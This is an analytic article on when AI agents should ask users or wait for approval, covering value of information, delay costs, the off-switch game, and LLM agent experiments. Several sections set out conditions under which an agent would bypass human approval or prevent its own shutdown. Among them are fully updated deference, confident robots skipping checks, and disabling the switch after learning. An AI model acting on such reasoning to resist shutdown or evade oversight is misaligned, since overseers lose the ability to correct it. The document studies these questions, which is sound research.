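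Wang and colleagues prove that having other work to do can make it better for an agent to ask sooner. Suppose that an interruption, an answer and a period of delay each cost 1, that the person is available half the time, and that a single search costing 0.1 has a 50% chance of settling the matter. If the agent has nothing else to do, searching first has an expected cost of 3.1, against 3.3 for asking first. If it also has one period of unrelated work to finish, asking first costs 3.55 and searching first costs 3.6. Asking first becomes the better choice because the answer can arrive while the agent works, whereas searching takes time away from that work.

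When several agents ask the same person questions, each question can also delay the others. Wang and colleagues show that if two agents both need an answer and have nothing else to do, sharing the person adds a loss equal to the smaller of the two tasks' losses per period times the average wait. If the tasks lose 4 and 1 per period and the person is available half the time, the average wait is two periods and the added loss is 2. An agent that considers only its own task ignores this loss and tends to ask too often.

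A person also cannot always decide which question to answer first by scoring each one separately. In another example from the same paper, task A is urgent, but its agent will probably find the detail it needs by searching. Task B is less urgent, but its agent probably won't find what it needs. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, they should answer B first, because A's agent will probably manage without help, leaving the person free for the third task.

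How much an interruption disrupts someone depends on when it comes. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites work by Adamczyk and Bailey showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task, and work by Mark and colleagues measuring what it takes to recover from a badly timed one. Horvitz studied when LookOut should offer help and found that users preferred to spend more time on longer messages before accepting it, though the relationship flattened out for the shortest and longest messages. LookOut could learn a user's own pattern and delay its offer to match.

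A user's attention has no agreed value, so *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) reports an agent's results separately from its demands on the user. It then calculates how much a user would have to value their attention for two policies to be equally good. Users who value it more than that should prefer the policy that asks less. For the folder at ε = 1%, asking and deleting are equally good at 0.98 per question, and each user can decide whether their attention is worth more or less than that.

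Besides counting questions, the same paper adds a penalty for a question that is hard to read and another for one with a low expected value, such as a question whose answer was already in the conversation. A designer who includes the second penalty in the cost of asking and then subtracts that cost from the value of information risks counting the low value twice.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* also considers a fixed budget of questions, which works like a cost per question but doesn't require anyone to set that cost. Suppose an assistant may ask three questions today and has five candidates, worth 1.9, 1.2, 0.98, 0.49 and 0.1 if asked separately. It should ask the first three, as it would if it had no budget limit and each question had a cost between 0.49 and 0.98. A budget is less flexible than a cost, though, because the assistant must drop seven questions on a day when ten are worth more than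 1 each.

### Waiting for the answer

Delay often matters more than the user's fifteen seconds. Marschak complained in 1969 that statistical theory left out whether a sample took an hour or a month to collect, although practising statisticians surely considered it. He suggested discounting the benefit of a decision according to how late the decision comes, then subtracting the other costs.

Let d be the fraction of an action's value that remains after the wait. The agent should ask only if

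d · E[V(b′)] − c > V(b)

Multiplying by d makes sense only if zero utility has a definite meaning, which wasn't necessary until now. Zero has to be the utility of the outcome where nobody ever acts, which for the folder means the files stay where they are.

At ε = 1%, deleting immediately is worth 9 and choosing after a perfect answer is worth 9.98. If the question has no other cost, waiting is better only if d is more than 9/9.98, or about 90.2%, which means the delay must destroy less than about 9.8% of the value. If asking also has a cost of 0.5, the delay must destroy less than about 4.8%.

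The next table gives the limit for other levels of doubt, again assuming no other cost. The last column converts the limit into a time, assuming the value of tidying the disk falls by 1% an hour.

| ε | Act now | Choose after a perfect answer | Largest loss of value worth accepting | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.998 | 0.98% | 1 hour |
| 1% | 9 | 9.98 | 9.8% | 10 hours |
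| 2% | 8 | 9.96 | 19.7% | 22 hours |
| 5% | 8 | 9.9 | 19.2% | 21 hours |
| 20% | 8 | 9.6 | 16.7% | 18 hours |

Rearranging the formula shows what the answer has to make up for:

Value of information > c + (1 − d) · E[V(b′)]

Delay removes a fraction of all the value the agent expects to achieve, including what it could have achieved without asking, while the answer adds only the improvement. Delay therefore loses the most value when the action is already valuable. Suppose tidying the folder also makes room for an urgent backup, which adds 100 whether the assistant deletes or archives. At ε = 1%, a perfect answer is still worth 0.98, but waiting now delays something worth about 110, so the assistant should wait only if the delay destroys less than 0.9% of that value.

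An agent with no good option loses little by waiting for an answer. If its best guess is worth only 0.1 and a perfect answer would raise this by the same 0.98, waiting is better than guessing even if the delay destroys 90% of the value.

Treating the loss from delay as a single fraction is a simplification. A delay might reduce the benefit of a good deletion without making a bad one any less harmful, and an imperfect answer can still lead to a bad deletion. Parts of a task can also lose value at different rates, in which case the agent may be able to secure the urgent part and wait for the rest. For example, the assistant could archive the folder now, for a utility of 8, and delete it later if the user agrees, so that only the extra 2 has to wait. At ε = 1%, this plan beats deleting immediately as long as the delay destroys less than about 49% of that extra value, compared with the limit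 of 9.8% if the assistant does nothing until it hears back.

Agents also rarely know how long a reply will take. Suppose half of all users reply at once and the others reply only after the value has fallen by 30%. On average 85% of the value remains, so at ε = 1% an assistant that always waits gets about 8.48, less than the 9 from deleting immediately. But it could ask, wait a minute, and delete the folder if it has heard nothing. If slow repliers are no more likely than fast ones to need the files, this is worth 9.49 before counting any other downsides. A question may therefore be worth asking with a deadline even if it isn't worth waiting indefinitely for the reply. LookOut did something similar. If the user ignored its question, it waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want its help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

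Delay matters partly because of what Marschak calls impatience, the preference for having a benefit sooner. It also matters because of obsolescence, where the facts change before anyone acts on them. A user who approves a deletion on Monday may have started working in the folder by Thursday, so waiting can make the answer out of date as well as postpone the action. Marschak thought obsolescence could be the more powerful reason to hurry.

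### One answer for many decisions

A question that isn't worth asking for one decision can be worth asking if the answer settles several. At ε = 0.1%, a perfect answer about one folder is worth 0.098, far less than the 0.5 cost of asking. Suppose the assistant has ten such folders, and the user needs files in either all of them or none. One answer then settles all ten decisions and is worth 0.98, so asking has a net value of 0.48. At least six folders are needed for the answer to be worth more than the cost of asking.

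An assistant that considers the folders one at a time misses this. It compares 0.098 with 0.5 for each folder and deletes all ten without asking. It should ask before the first deletion, because an answer that comes after the fifth can protect only the remaining five.

If one answer settles n decisions, the lower limit for asking falls to c/(nL). For ten folders it is 0.051%, the same as for one folder with ten times as much at stake. The upper limit rises from 75% to 97.5%, because permission to delete now brings a gain of 2 on each of the ten folders. Marschak makes the related point that, in some important cases, whole information systems yield the greatest surplus of benefit over cost when people use them on a large scale.

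The saving is greatest when one fact determines all the decisions. If each of the ten folders has an independent 0.1% chance of containing something the user needs, learning about one folder doesn't help the assistant decide about the others. Ten separate questions would cost 5 and be worth 0.98. The assistant could instead ask one question, "Do you need anything in any of these ten folders?", and archive all ten if the user says yes. This question is worth about 0.80, so it is also worth asking at a cost of 0.5, if the user can check ten folders as easily as one. It is worth less than 0.98 because, after a yes, the assistant usually archives nine folders it could have deleted.

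An answer that is worthless for one folder is also worthless for ten if the same mistake would apply to all of them. An example is an answer from a user who is right only 90% of the time when ε is 0.1%.

Stored answers also go out of date. Suppose the user's wishes have a 10% chance of changing between one folder and the next, and that when they do, the assistant notices and goes back to its original belief. The answer is then worth about 0.64 over ten folders instead of 0.98, and never more than 0.98 over any number of folders.

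An older answer can be better to reuse than the most recent one. Marschak gives the example of someone in a Catholic country deciding on a Thursday where to eat on Sunday. Restaurants there serve special menus on Fridays and Sundays, so last Sunday's menu is a better guide than this Friday's. Similarly, what a user said last month about old tax folders may reveal more about another tax folder than what they said yesterday about holiday photographs.

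## Waiting for a person's approval: the off-switch game

An AI agent can ask a person for permission as well as for information. It proposes an action, waits, and goes ahead only if the person doesn't stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) work out when an agent that could avoid this check would choose to accept it. They were responding to Omohundro's worry that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

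Their game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person. The result is worth U to the person.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either lets it act, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

The robot's only aim is to maximise the person's utility. The person knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it.

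### The incentive to wait

Suppose the person never makes a mistake, and so stops the robot exactly when U is negative. Write E[U; U > 0] for the average of U with every negative value counted as zero. This is what waiting is worth. Without waiting, the robot gets E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off, whichever is larger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the difference Δ, the robot's incentive to wait:

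Δ = E[U; U > 0] − max(E[U], 0)

Since E[U] equals E[U; U > 0] − E[−U; U < 0], there are two cases. A robot that would otherwise act gains E[−U; U < 0] by waiting, which is the harm the person would prevent. A robot that would otherwise switch itself off gains E[U; U > 0], the benefit it would have missed. In each case the gain is the smaller of the two quantities, so

Δ = the smaller of E[U; U > 0] and E[−U; U < 0]

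This is the value of a perfect answer to the question "Is U above zero?" The person's decision reveals only the sign of U, which is all a robot needs to choose between acting and stopping. The two quantities are the weighted regrets in Marschak's rule for two actions. For the folder of duplicate files, if archiving counts as zero, deleting is worth 2 or −98. At ε = 1%, Δ is the smaller of 1.98 and 0.98, which matches the earlier value of 0.98 for a perfect answer.

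Δ is zero when the robot is sure of the sign of U, and above zero when it thinks U could be either positive or negative. A robot that thinks U could be anything from 1 to 1,000 is very uncertain, but it has no incentive to wait because it would act whatever the number is.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, repeats an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice will approve with 60% probability, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 and Δ is 8. If Rob instead thinks the value lies between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5, so Δ falls to 0.5.

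The robot has an incentive to wait only because the person's choice depends on U. Suppose instead that the robot waits while a lightning storm, which is unrelated to U, may cut its power, so that it gets to act with probability p. Waiting is then worth p · E[U], which is never more than the better of acting immediately, worth E[U], and switching off, worth 0. A robot that believed the person's choice was also unrelated to U would have no reason to leave the person an off switch.

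### How fast the incentive shrinks

Let the robot's belief about U be a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

Δ = σ · φ(μ/σ) − |μ| · Φ(−|μ|/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point. With σ = 1, this gives:

| Mean of U | Chance that the action is harmful | Δ | Δ after a waiting cost of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.399 | 0.389 |
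| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.0085 | −0.0015 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.0004 | −0.0096 |

The robot always gains something from a check that carries no penalty, but with a penalty of 0.01 it should wait only if the mean is below about 1.94. Cutting the penalty to 0.001 raises that limit only to about 2.72. A fairly confident robot will therefore skip the check even if the penalty for waiting is very small.

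As the mean rises from 1 to 3, the chance of harm falls by a factor of about 120 and Δ by a factor of about 220. Δ falls faster because, under a normal belief, the average harm when harm occurs also shrinks, but in the folder example a wrong deletion loses 98 however unlikely it is. If the robot with a mean of 3 also assigns a 0.1% chance to a disaster worth −100, Δ rises from 0.0004 to about 0.1 (close to the ε × L bound), and waiting is worthwhile again even if it lowers the payoff by 0.01. The tiny figures in the table depend heavily on the assumption that extreme harm is almost impossible.

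A designer could make a robot more willing to wait by making it less certain. At a mean of 2, doubling the standard deviation raises Δ from 0.0085 to 0.167. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty than that strengthened the incentive to wait but made the robot less useful, because a robot that is too uncertain can't identify which action to propose. Its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

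### People who make mistakes

An assistant that asks a question can ignore the reply, so a free answer never has negative value. But a robot that waits in the off-switch game must accept the person's decision, so its incentive to wait can be negative.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) derives a formula for the value of waiting that holds for any belief and any error rates. The formula multiplies the chance that the action is good by the chance that the person approves a good action and by the average benefit, then subtracts the matching product for harmful actions that the person approves by mistake. For the folder at ε = 0.1%, with a user who is right 90% of the time, Δ is −0.11, so an assistant that heeds every warning does 0.11 worse than one that ignores them all.

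People make more mistakes when a decision is close than when it is obvious. Suppose the person judges U with a normally distributed error and approves whenever their estimate is positive. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the person wrongly rejects an action worth 1 about 2% of the time and wrongly approves one worth −0.5 about 16% of the time. The robot's uncertainty about U again has a standard deviation of 1.

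| Mean of U | Δ with no mistakes | Δ with an error of 0.5 | Δ with an error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.357 | 0.282 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.054 | −0.020 |
| 2 | 0.0085 | −0.0016 | −0.054 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | −0.0012 | −0.021 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a formula that explains the pattern. For a normal belief,

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π is the probability that the person approves, and π′ is how quickly π rises as U rises. A correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the robot's gain from corrections depending on U. The second is the loss corrections would cause if they were independent of U. With a mean of 2 and an error of 0.5, the first term is 0.0720 and the second is 0.0736, so waiting leaves the robot slightly worse off.

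A robot that is completely certain of U gains nothing from the first term, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that it has no reason to accept a check from anyone who might be wrong. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. What the car should do is clear, and the toddler's use of an off switch would be little evidence of whether the car was doing it. Most people would agree that this car should not defer to the toddler. But the same calculation applies when the robot's certainty is mistaken and an adult sees something it has missed.

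### When messages cost something

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) change the game so that the robot has to learn what the person wants. The person first sends a message stating some of their preferences between options. The robot estimates the person's utilities from this message and picks a new option to recommend. It can then carry out the recommendation, leave things as they are, or defer to the person.

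If messages are free, the results match those of the original game. An uncertain robot always does best to defer to a person who makes no mistakes. A robot that is certain is indifferent about deferring to such a person, and never defers to one who makes mistakes. In 1,000 simulations with 30 imperfect preferences each, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred. Robots that also tracked the estimate's uncertainty sometimes deferred, even if they calculated it only roughly.

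If each message lowers the robot's utility, the certain robot is no longer indifferent about deferring. It gains nothing by deferring and loses utility, so it never defers, even to a person who is always right. The uncertain robot defers only if the expected benefit exceeds the loss, which is the rule that the net value of asking must be positive. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep their supervisory role should not penalise the robot for sending messages. But removing a designer's penalty wouldn't save the time a person spends reading requests, and a robot told to ignore that time would ask too often.

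Benavoli and colleagues also point out that people can seem less reliable than they are. Someone forced to choose between two options they can't rank may pick differently on different days. A robot that assumes every choice reflects a firm preference will treat the change as an error and become less willing to defer. Letting people reply "I can't compare these" would avoid this.

### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

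In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that a robot can then do better by not waiting for approval, even from a person who reasons perfectly.

In one of their examples, an assistant has written code to delete some files. The user's operating system is either version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only the user knows which. The code suits either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely:

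| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user should approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, where the risk of a crash is too great. This plan is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-version code at once and waits only with new-version code. This is better because old-version code does little harm when it fails, and because the user, who can't see which code they are approving, would refuse it on version 1.0, which is where it works.

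If the assistant could tell the user which code it had written, the user would approve only code that works, for an average payoff of 2, and the assistant could safely wait every time. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI system can always defer if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can pass on everything it has observed. But in some games, giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange a limited number of messages, makes the AI system defer less often under the best joint plan.

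### Neth's objections

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped that a robot uncertain about human preferences would accept an off switch without anyone having to write down those preferences correctly. Neth argues that such a robot might not accept one, either because it doesn't value learning or because it doesn't expect to learn what people actually prefer.

The second problem arises even for a robot that satisfies every condition of the theorem about free information. The more confident version of Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Let m be the probability that Alice's reply doesn't match her real preference, perhaps because Rob misheard or because she was being polite. Asking is worth 40.5 − 41m and booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob should book without asking if m is more than about 1.2%. For any positive m, a robot that is confident enough will do the same.

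If Rob's belief is accurate, this is the right decision, and Alice would lose by insisting on approval. But if the hotel's value to her really lies between −40 and 60, and m is 2%, asking first would yield about 17.5 on average, while booking without asking, as Rob does, yields 10. Whether Rob defers when it should depends on the belief it started with. Neth points out that writing down the right starting belief is presumably as hard as writing down the right preferences, the problem the off switch was supposed to avoid.

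Letting Rob hear the reply and then choose freely doesn't help Alice either. At m = 2%, Rob would think a refusal about 84% likely to be genuine but would still book the hotel. By Rob's estimate, ignoring a genuine refusal would lose 5 on average, while obeying a mistaken one would lose 45.

Neth's other objection is that the theorem requires the robot to be certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Real systems will have to approximate it, and a sensible one will allow for the chance that its updating goes wrong. Neth shows that any such chance makes it rational to refuse free information in some decisions.

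Refusals wouldn't necessarily be common, because a small chance of misusing a valuable answer doesn't matter much. But Δ becomes very small when the robot is confident. At a mean of 3 in the first table, a one-in-10,000 chance of reacting to the reply in a way that loses 4 is enough to make waiting a bad choice.

### Agents that can rationally decline free evidence

Some agents have reason to avoid evidence even if they update on it correctly. Some of these agents don't maximise expected utility. For example, an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse evidence because it could be misleading.

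Neth also cites work by Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld on agents with imprecise probabilities, which hold a range of probabilities for an event instead of a single number. Suppose such an agent judges each option by its lowest expected utility across the range. It can take 4 for certain, or a bet that pays 10 if a fair coin has landed heads. The bet is worth 5, so the agent takes it. Now someone offers to tell the agent whether the coin matches a second coin, whose bias is completely unknown. If they match, the chance that the first coin landed heads equals the second coin's chance of landing heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If they don't match, the chance that the first coin landed heads could also be anything from 0 to 1. Either way, the bet's lowest expected utility becomes 0, and the agent takes the 4. It can foresee that listening will make it give up an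 option now worth 5 for one worth 4, so it would rather not hear. Some theories of imprecise probability require an agent to refuse the information in such cases, while others only permit it.

Das's *The Value of Biased Information* gives cases in which an agent has precise probabilities, follows Bayes' rule and still does better by not looking. In one, someone about to look at a wall is 99% sure that it is red. There is a 1% chance that it is white and lit by a red lamp, in which case it will look the same. They can take 0.995 for certain, or a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red. Before looking, the bet is worth 0.99, so they should take the certain amount.

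Many philosophers hold that a person who looks at a wall can gain evidence about the wall itself, not merely about how it appears. Suppose this viewer's evidence will be "the wall is red" even if the lamp is on. After looking, they will be certain that the wall is red and take the bet. Before looking, they estimate that looking will lower their expected payoff from 0.995 to 0.99. The proof that free information is never harmful assumed that posteriors average out to the prior, but here the posterior is always 100% while the prior is 99%.

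Das shows that this can happen even if the evidence is always true. This time the viewer is 99% sure that the wall is both red and made of sandalwood. There is a 0.5% chance that only the colour is fake, a 0.5% chance that only the smell is, and no chance that both are. If the colour is fake, the viewer learns that the wall is sandalwood, which rules out a fake smell but not a fake colour. Their confidence that the wall is both red and sandalwood rises to about 99.5%. The same happens if the smell is fake. If neither is fake, their confidence rises to 100%. Since it rises in every case, a suitable pair of bets makes it better not to look.

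An agent that waits for permission can be in the same position as the viewer of the red wall. If it records "the user approved" whenever it receives a message that looks like an approval, it will be as certain after a forged message as after a real one. It would avoid this problem by recording only that the message arrived, then estimating how likely it was to be genuine.

### The incentive over time

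A robot that keeps working for the same person learns from each decision, so its incentive to wait usually fades. Suppose its estimate of U for some recurring action starts with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and each observation of the person's reaction measures U with a random error whose standard deviation is also 1. If the observations average 1, the mean stays at 1 and the standard deviation shrinks. Δ falls from 0.083 at the start to 0.0042 after three observations and 0.00013 after eight. If waiting reduces the payoff by 0.01, a robot that judged each request separately would stop waiting after two observations.

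Learning can also stop before the uncertainty is gone. An agent that expects no future observation to change its belief will act as if it had one fixed utility function, the probability-weighted average of its hypotheses. In *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, michaelcohen (2023) therefore argues that an agent's caution depends on how much it expects to learn about its utility function, not on how uncertain it is. The researcher Rohin Shah replied that designers talk about uncertainty because that is what they add to the code, but agreed that uncertainty makes a difference only while there is something left to learn.

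Even expected information gain can overstate the incentive, because an answer can be informative without changing the action, as in the trip example. michaelcohen adds that expected information gain of any kind soon approaches zero.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that in their game the robot can learn about U only by letting the person use the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

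Alignment researchers have developed this into an argument called the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose an agent thinks that one of three goals is the right one, with equal probability, and that people know which. The result is worth 10 if the agent pursues the right goal and 1 if it pursues a wrong one, so acting on a guess is worth 4 on average. If people switch the agent off and pursue the right goal themselves, less skilfully, the result is worth 7, so the agent would rather let them do that than guess. But it could also keep running, work out the right goal by watching how people behave, and then pursue it. If the delay reduces the result only to 9, this is the best plan. It fails if people switch the agent off first, so the agent may try to stop them.

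The robot defers only if people are better at pursuing the right goal than it would be after learning. If watching people and then acting were worth only 6, it would accept the switch.

The argument leaves out the case where one outcome is nearly the best for all three goals. If some compromise were worth 9.8 under every goal, the agent would choose it immediately, because learning could add at most 0.2 and letting people take over would lose 2.8. So when one outcome is nearly the best under every possible goal, the agent has no reason to defer, even before it has learned anything.

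The agent would defer to people only if it believed that their choices reflected what they wanted, and in that case it could learn from those choices. If a designer tried to keep the agent uncertain by making it believe that people's behaviour reveals nothing about the right goal, it would have no reason to think that people would pursue that goal after switching it off.

Defenders of uncertain utility functions reply that this is less of a problem than it seems. Suppose the true goal is among the three. The agent refuses to be switched off because it expects to achieve more of what people want by staying on. Switching it off would then be a mistake by people's own standards, unless the agent has made an error of fact, which more capable agents should do less often. On this view, the main danger is an agent that gave the true goal no probability, or one whose developers rewarded effective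 action more than accurate belief.

Critics answer that an agent's starting assumptions determine what it will count as an error. If it interprets human behaviour wrongly, more evidence and more intelligence may only make it surer of the wrong conclusion. Many researchers wanted a dependable off switch because they doubted that anyone could write a learning procedure that would eventually arrive at the right values. Making an agent uncertain about human values doesn't remove the need for such a procedure, though it could still be useful for a while if agents have much left to learn.

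In the discussion with michaelcohen, Shah did not find the argument about full updating very compelling. Shah objected instead that it is hard to guarantee that the agent's hypotheses include the truth, and hard to specify how it should interpret what people do as evidence of what they want. If both problems were somehow solved, Shah would be content for the agent to maximise expected utility, even though it would prevent people from switching it off. Such an agent would be "aligned but not corrigible", where corrigible means willing to let people correct it or shut it down. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether people could ever be confident enough in solutions to those problems to give up the off switch.

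Benavoli and colleagues propose an off switch that doesn't depend on the value of information. Their robot ranks outcomes first by whether it obeyed an instruction to shut down, and only then by how well it did its task. No gain on the task can make up for disobedience, so the robot obeys however sure it is and however little it expects to learn. However, a robot would struggle to learn this ranking from examples of people's choices, so designers would have to build it in. The ranking also covers only instructions that people give, so the robot may still do something harmful before anyone knows to stop it.

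## Experiments with AI agents that decide whether to ask

A robot in the off-switch game starts with a belief and a set of payoffs, but an agent built on a language model has to produce both from a request such as "book me a flight to London". Researchers have begun to test whether the resulting numbers are good enough for the agent to use in deciding when to ask.

### From a request to a number

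Dong and colleagues' agent works in six steps, most of which are prompts to the same language model:

1. The model gives a probability to each hypothesis about what the user wants.
2. It drafts a few questions (five in the guessing games), each with a short list of possible answers.
3. For each question, it predicts what the user would say under each hypothesis. Weighting these predictions by the hypotheses' probabilities gives the chance of each answer.
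4. The agent adds an imagined answer to the conversation, and the model estimates the probabilities again. The agent does this for every possible answer.
5. The agent scores its best action under each new belief and averages the scores. It then subtracts the score of its best action now and the cost of the question.
6. If any question comes out above zero, the agent asks the one with the highest result and starts again with the real reply. Otherwise it acts.

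Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent, REVOIR, doesn't need a ready-made list of hypotheses. When it answers an ambiguous question, the model writes five possible meanings. REVOIR uses a second prompt to rate how well each meaning fits the conversation, from 0 to 10, and converts the ratings into probabilities. It then drafts a response to each imagined reply and uses another prompt to grade the draft against each meaning. Both agents look only one question ahead.

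### Guessing games with different stakes

Dong and colleagues tested their agent on four tasks, using two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1, choose among 15 diagnoses for a reward of 10, predict which of three flights a user would prefer, and shop online from instructions with some details removed. They compared it with methods that asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, let the model judge whether to ask, or kept asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

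Two sample games with a penalty of 0.05 per question show why the stakes matter. In the diagnosis game, an agent using a 90% confidence threshold would have stopped after nine questions and chosen the wrong disease. The value-of-information agent asked thirteen and chose the right one. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent correctly guessed an alpaca after eight questions, while the threshold agent would have needed seventeen to reach 90% confidence.

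By the researchers' count, the method matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions. This is more impressive because they chose the rivals' settings afterwards to suit each task and cost, while the new method had no threshold to tune. But they counted some small losses as matches. With GPT-4.1, always asking 20 questions scored 14.40 in the guessing games at a cost of 0.01, while the new method scored 14.14. In the shopping task at a cost of 0.05, asking nothing scored 0.54 and the new method scored 0.52.

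The two clear failures happened with Gemini in the guessing games, when the researchers raised the penalty for asking a question. Each score combines ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information agent | Best rival | What the best rival did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asked until 90% confident |
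| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Always asked five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asked until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Asked nothing |

In the last row, the agent did worse than one that never asks. Unless this was bad luck, it overestimated how much the answers would help. An agent with accurate estimates asks only when it expects the answer to help more than asking hurts, so on average it can't do worse than an agent that never asks. Looking only one question ahead can't explain the result, since that only makes an agent undervalue questions.

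Luck may well have affected these results. The paper's appendix gives different scores for the same model and games, including 4.05 instead of 5.01 for the agent with a penalty of 0.05 per question, and 0.70 instead of 0 for asking nothing. But the appendix also has separate evidence that the agent asked too many questions. With the 0.05 penalty, it asked 4.2 questions per animal game and guessed right 15% of the time. It gained 0.15 and lost 0.21 per game, so it would have done better to guess without asking anything. Its good results in the diagnoses hid this loss.

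### Why an agent might ask too much

In the printed transcript of the animal game, the first answer established that the animal was a mammal. The model was then 5% confident in its best guess, and the same row lists the value of a question as 0.26. These figures are inconsistent. The best guess after a yes and the best guess after a no each had a probability of at most 5% before the question, so a yes/no answer can raise the chance of a correct guess to at most 10%, a gain of 0.05. The confidence figure may come from a different prompt than the belief used to value questions. Even so, a value of 0.26 is possible only if the agent was at least 26% sure of one animal when it knew only that the animal was a mammal.

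Several features of the method could inflate its estimates. One is that the model estimates its probabilities again after each imagined answer. Probabilities updated by Bayes' rule average out to the prior, but a language model's estimates may not. Suppose it gives a diagnosis 60% now, and would give the same diagnosis 70% after either a yes or a no. With a reward of 10 for a correct diagnosis, the formula gives the question a value of 1, although the agent will make the same diagnosis either way. An agent could avoid this error by comparing the best action after each answer with its present choice, using the new probabilities for both. For a perfect Bayesian, this gives the same result as the original formula, but it always gives zero when the choice doesn't change.

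The imagined answers may also be too informative. In the diagnosis task, the prompt requires a yes or no for each disease, based on its typical presentation. If two diseases are equally likely and a symptom is typical of only one, asking about it seems to be worth 5, but it is worth only 2 if 70% of patients fit the typical pattern. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diagnoses than for animals.

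Finally, the agent asks whichever question has the highest estimate, so it tends to choose one it has overestimated. Suppose five questions are each worth 0.15, asking one carries a penalty of 0.20, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.27 on average. At least one question will seem worth asking 84% of the time, and the agent will lose a net 0.05 each time it asks.

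Overestimating the value of questions may even have helped when the penalty for asking was low. If all 100 animals are equally likely, a question that halves the list raises the chance of a correct guess only from 1% to 2%, so it is worth 0.01. An agent that valued questions accurately but looked only one question ahead would not ask if the penalty were 0.05, although seven such questions would identify the animal for a total penalty of 0.35. An agent that overvalued its first few questions would ask them, which is the better choice.

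### Replacing the model's estimates with programs

In some tasks, an agent can compute what an answer would change instead of asking a language model to estimate it. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, 2026) built agents for a version of Battleship in which the player either asks a yes/no question about the hidden ships or fires at a square. Their agent turns each question into a short Python program and runs it on a sample of boards that fit what it has seen. It asks only if its chance of a hit after the answer, multiplied by 0.95, is higher than its chance of a hit now. If its best shot has a 50% chance, a question must raise that to above about 52.6%.

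The answer could provide no information for 18.5% of the questions Llama-4-Scout asked on its own and 14.6% of those GPT-4o asked. When a program picked the most informative of several draft questions, these figures fell to 0.2% and 1.2%. Yet the models' scores for hitting ships, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by less than 0.03, probably because they still chose their shots badly. When the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 and GPT-4o's from 0.45 to 0.78.

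The 42 human players and GPT-5 used about 8 of their 15 permitted questions, while the two weaker models working alone used 14 or 15. Questions carried no penalty in this game, so the extra ones weren't necessarily a mistake. Human pairs that asked more questions tended to score higher.

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies something close to the zero condition to programming. The system drafts questions about an incomplete specification and gives each one two plausible answers. It writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It discards the question if the majority output is the same for both answers on every input, or if there is no majority to compare.

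On a benchmark of 499 tasks, GPT-5.5 asked few questions when prompted directly. The benchmark counted about 59% of them as necessary, but they covered only 15% of all the necessary questions. With Fang and colleagues' full method, those figures were 50% and 37%. For the smaller GPT-5-mini, removing the comparison of programs lowered the share of its questions that were necessary from 36% to 28%, but the system found slightly more of the necessary questions. The comparison therefore discards some questions that matter, perhaps because the test inputs miss the relevant case. It also can't distinguish differences the user would care about from ones they would never notice, so it removes questions that are worth nothing but can't identify those worth too little to ask.

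When someone supplies the costs and probabilities, the rest of the calculation can be almost exact. Wang and colleagues used 864 artificial cases to test their method for several agents that share one person's attention. Its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible and 18–31% below the average costs of three standard rules for when to ask. For the language-model agents, getting the costs and probabilities is the harder problem.

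### Questions chosen by value or by information

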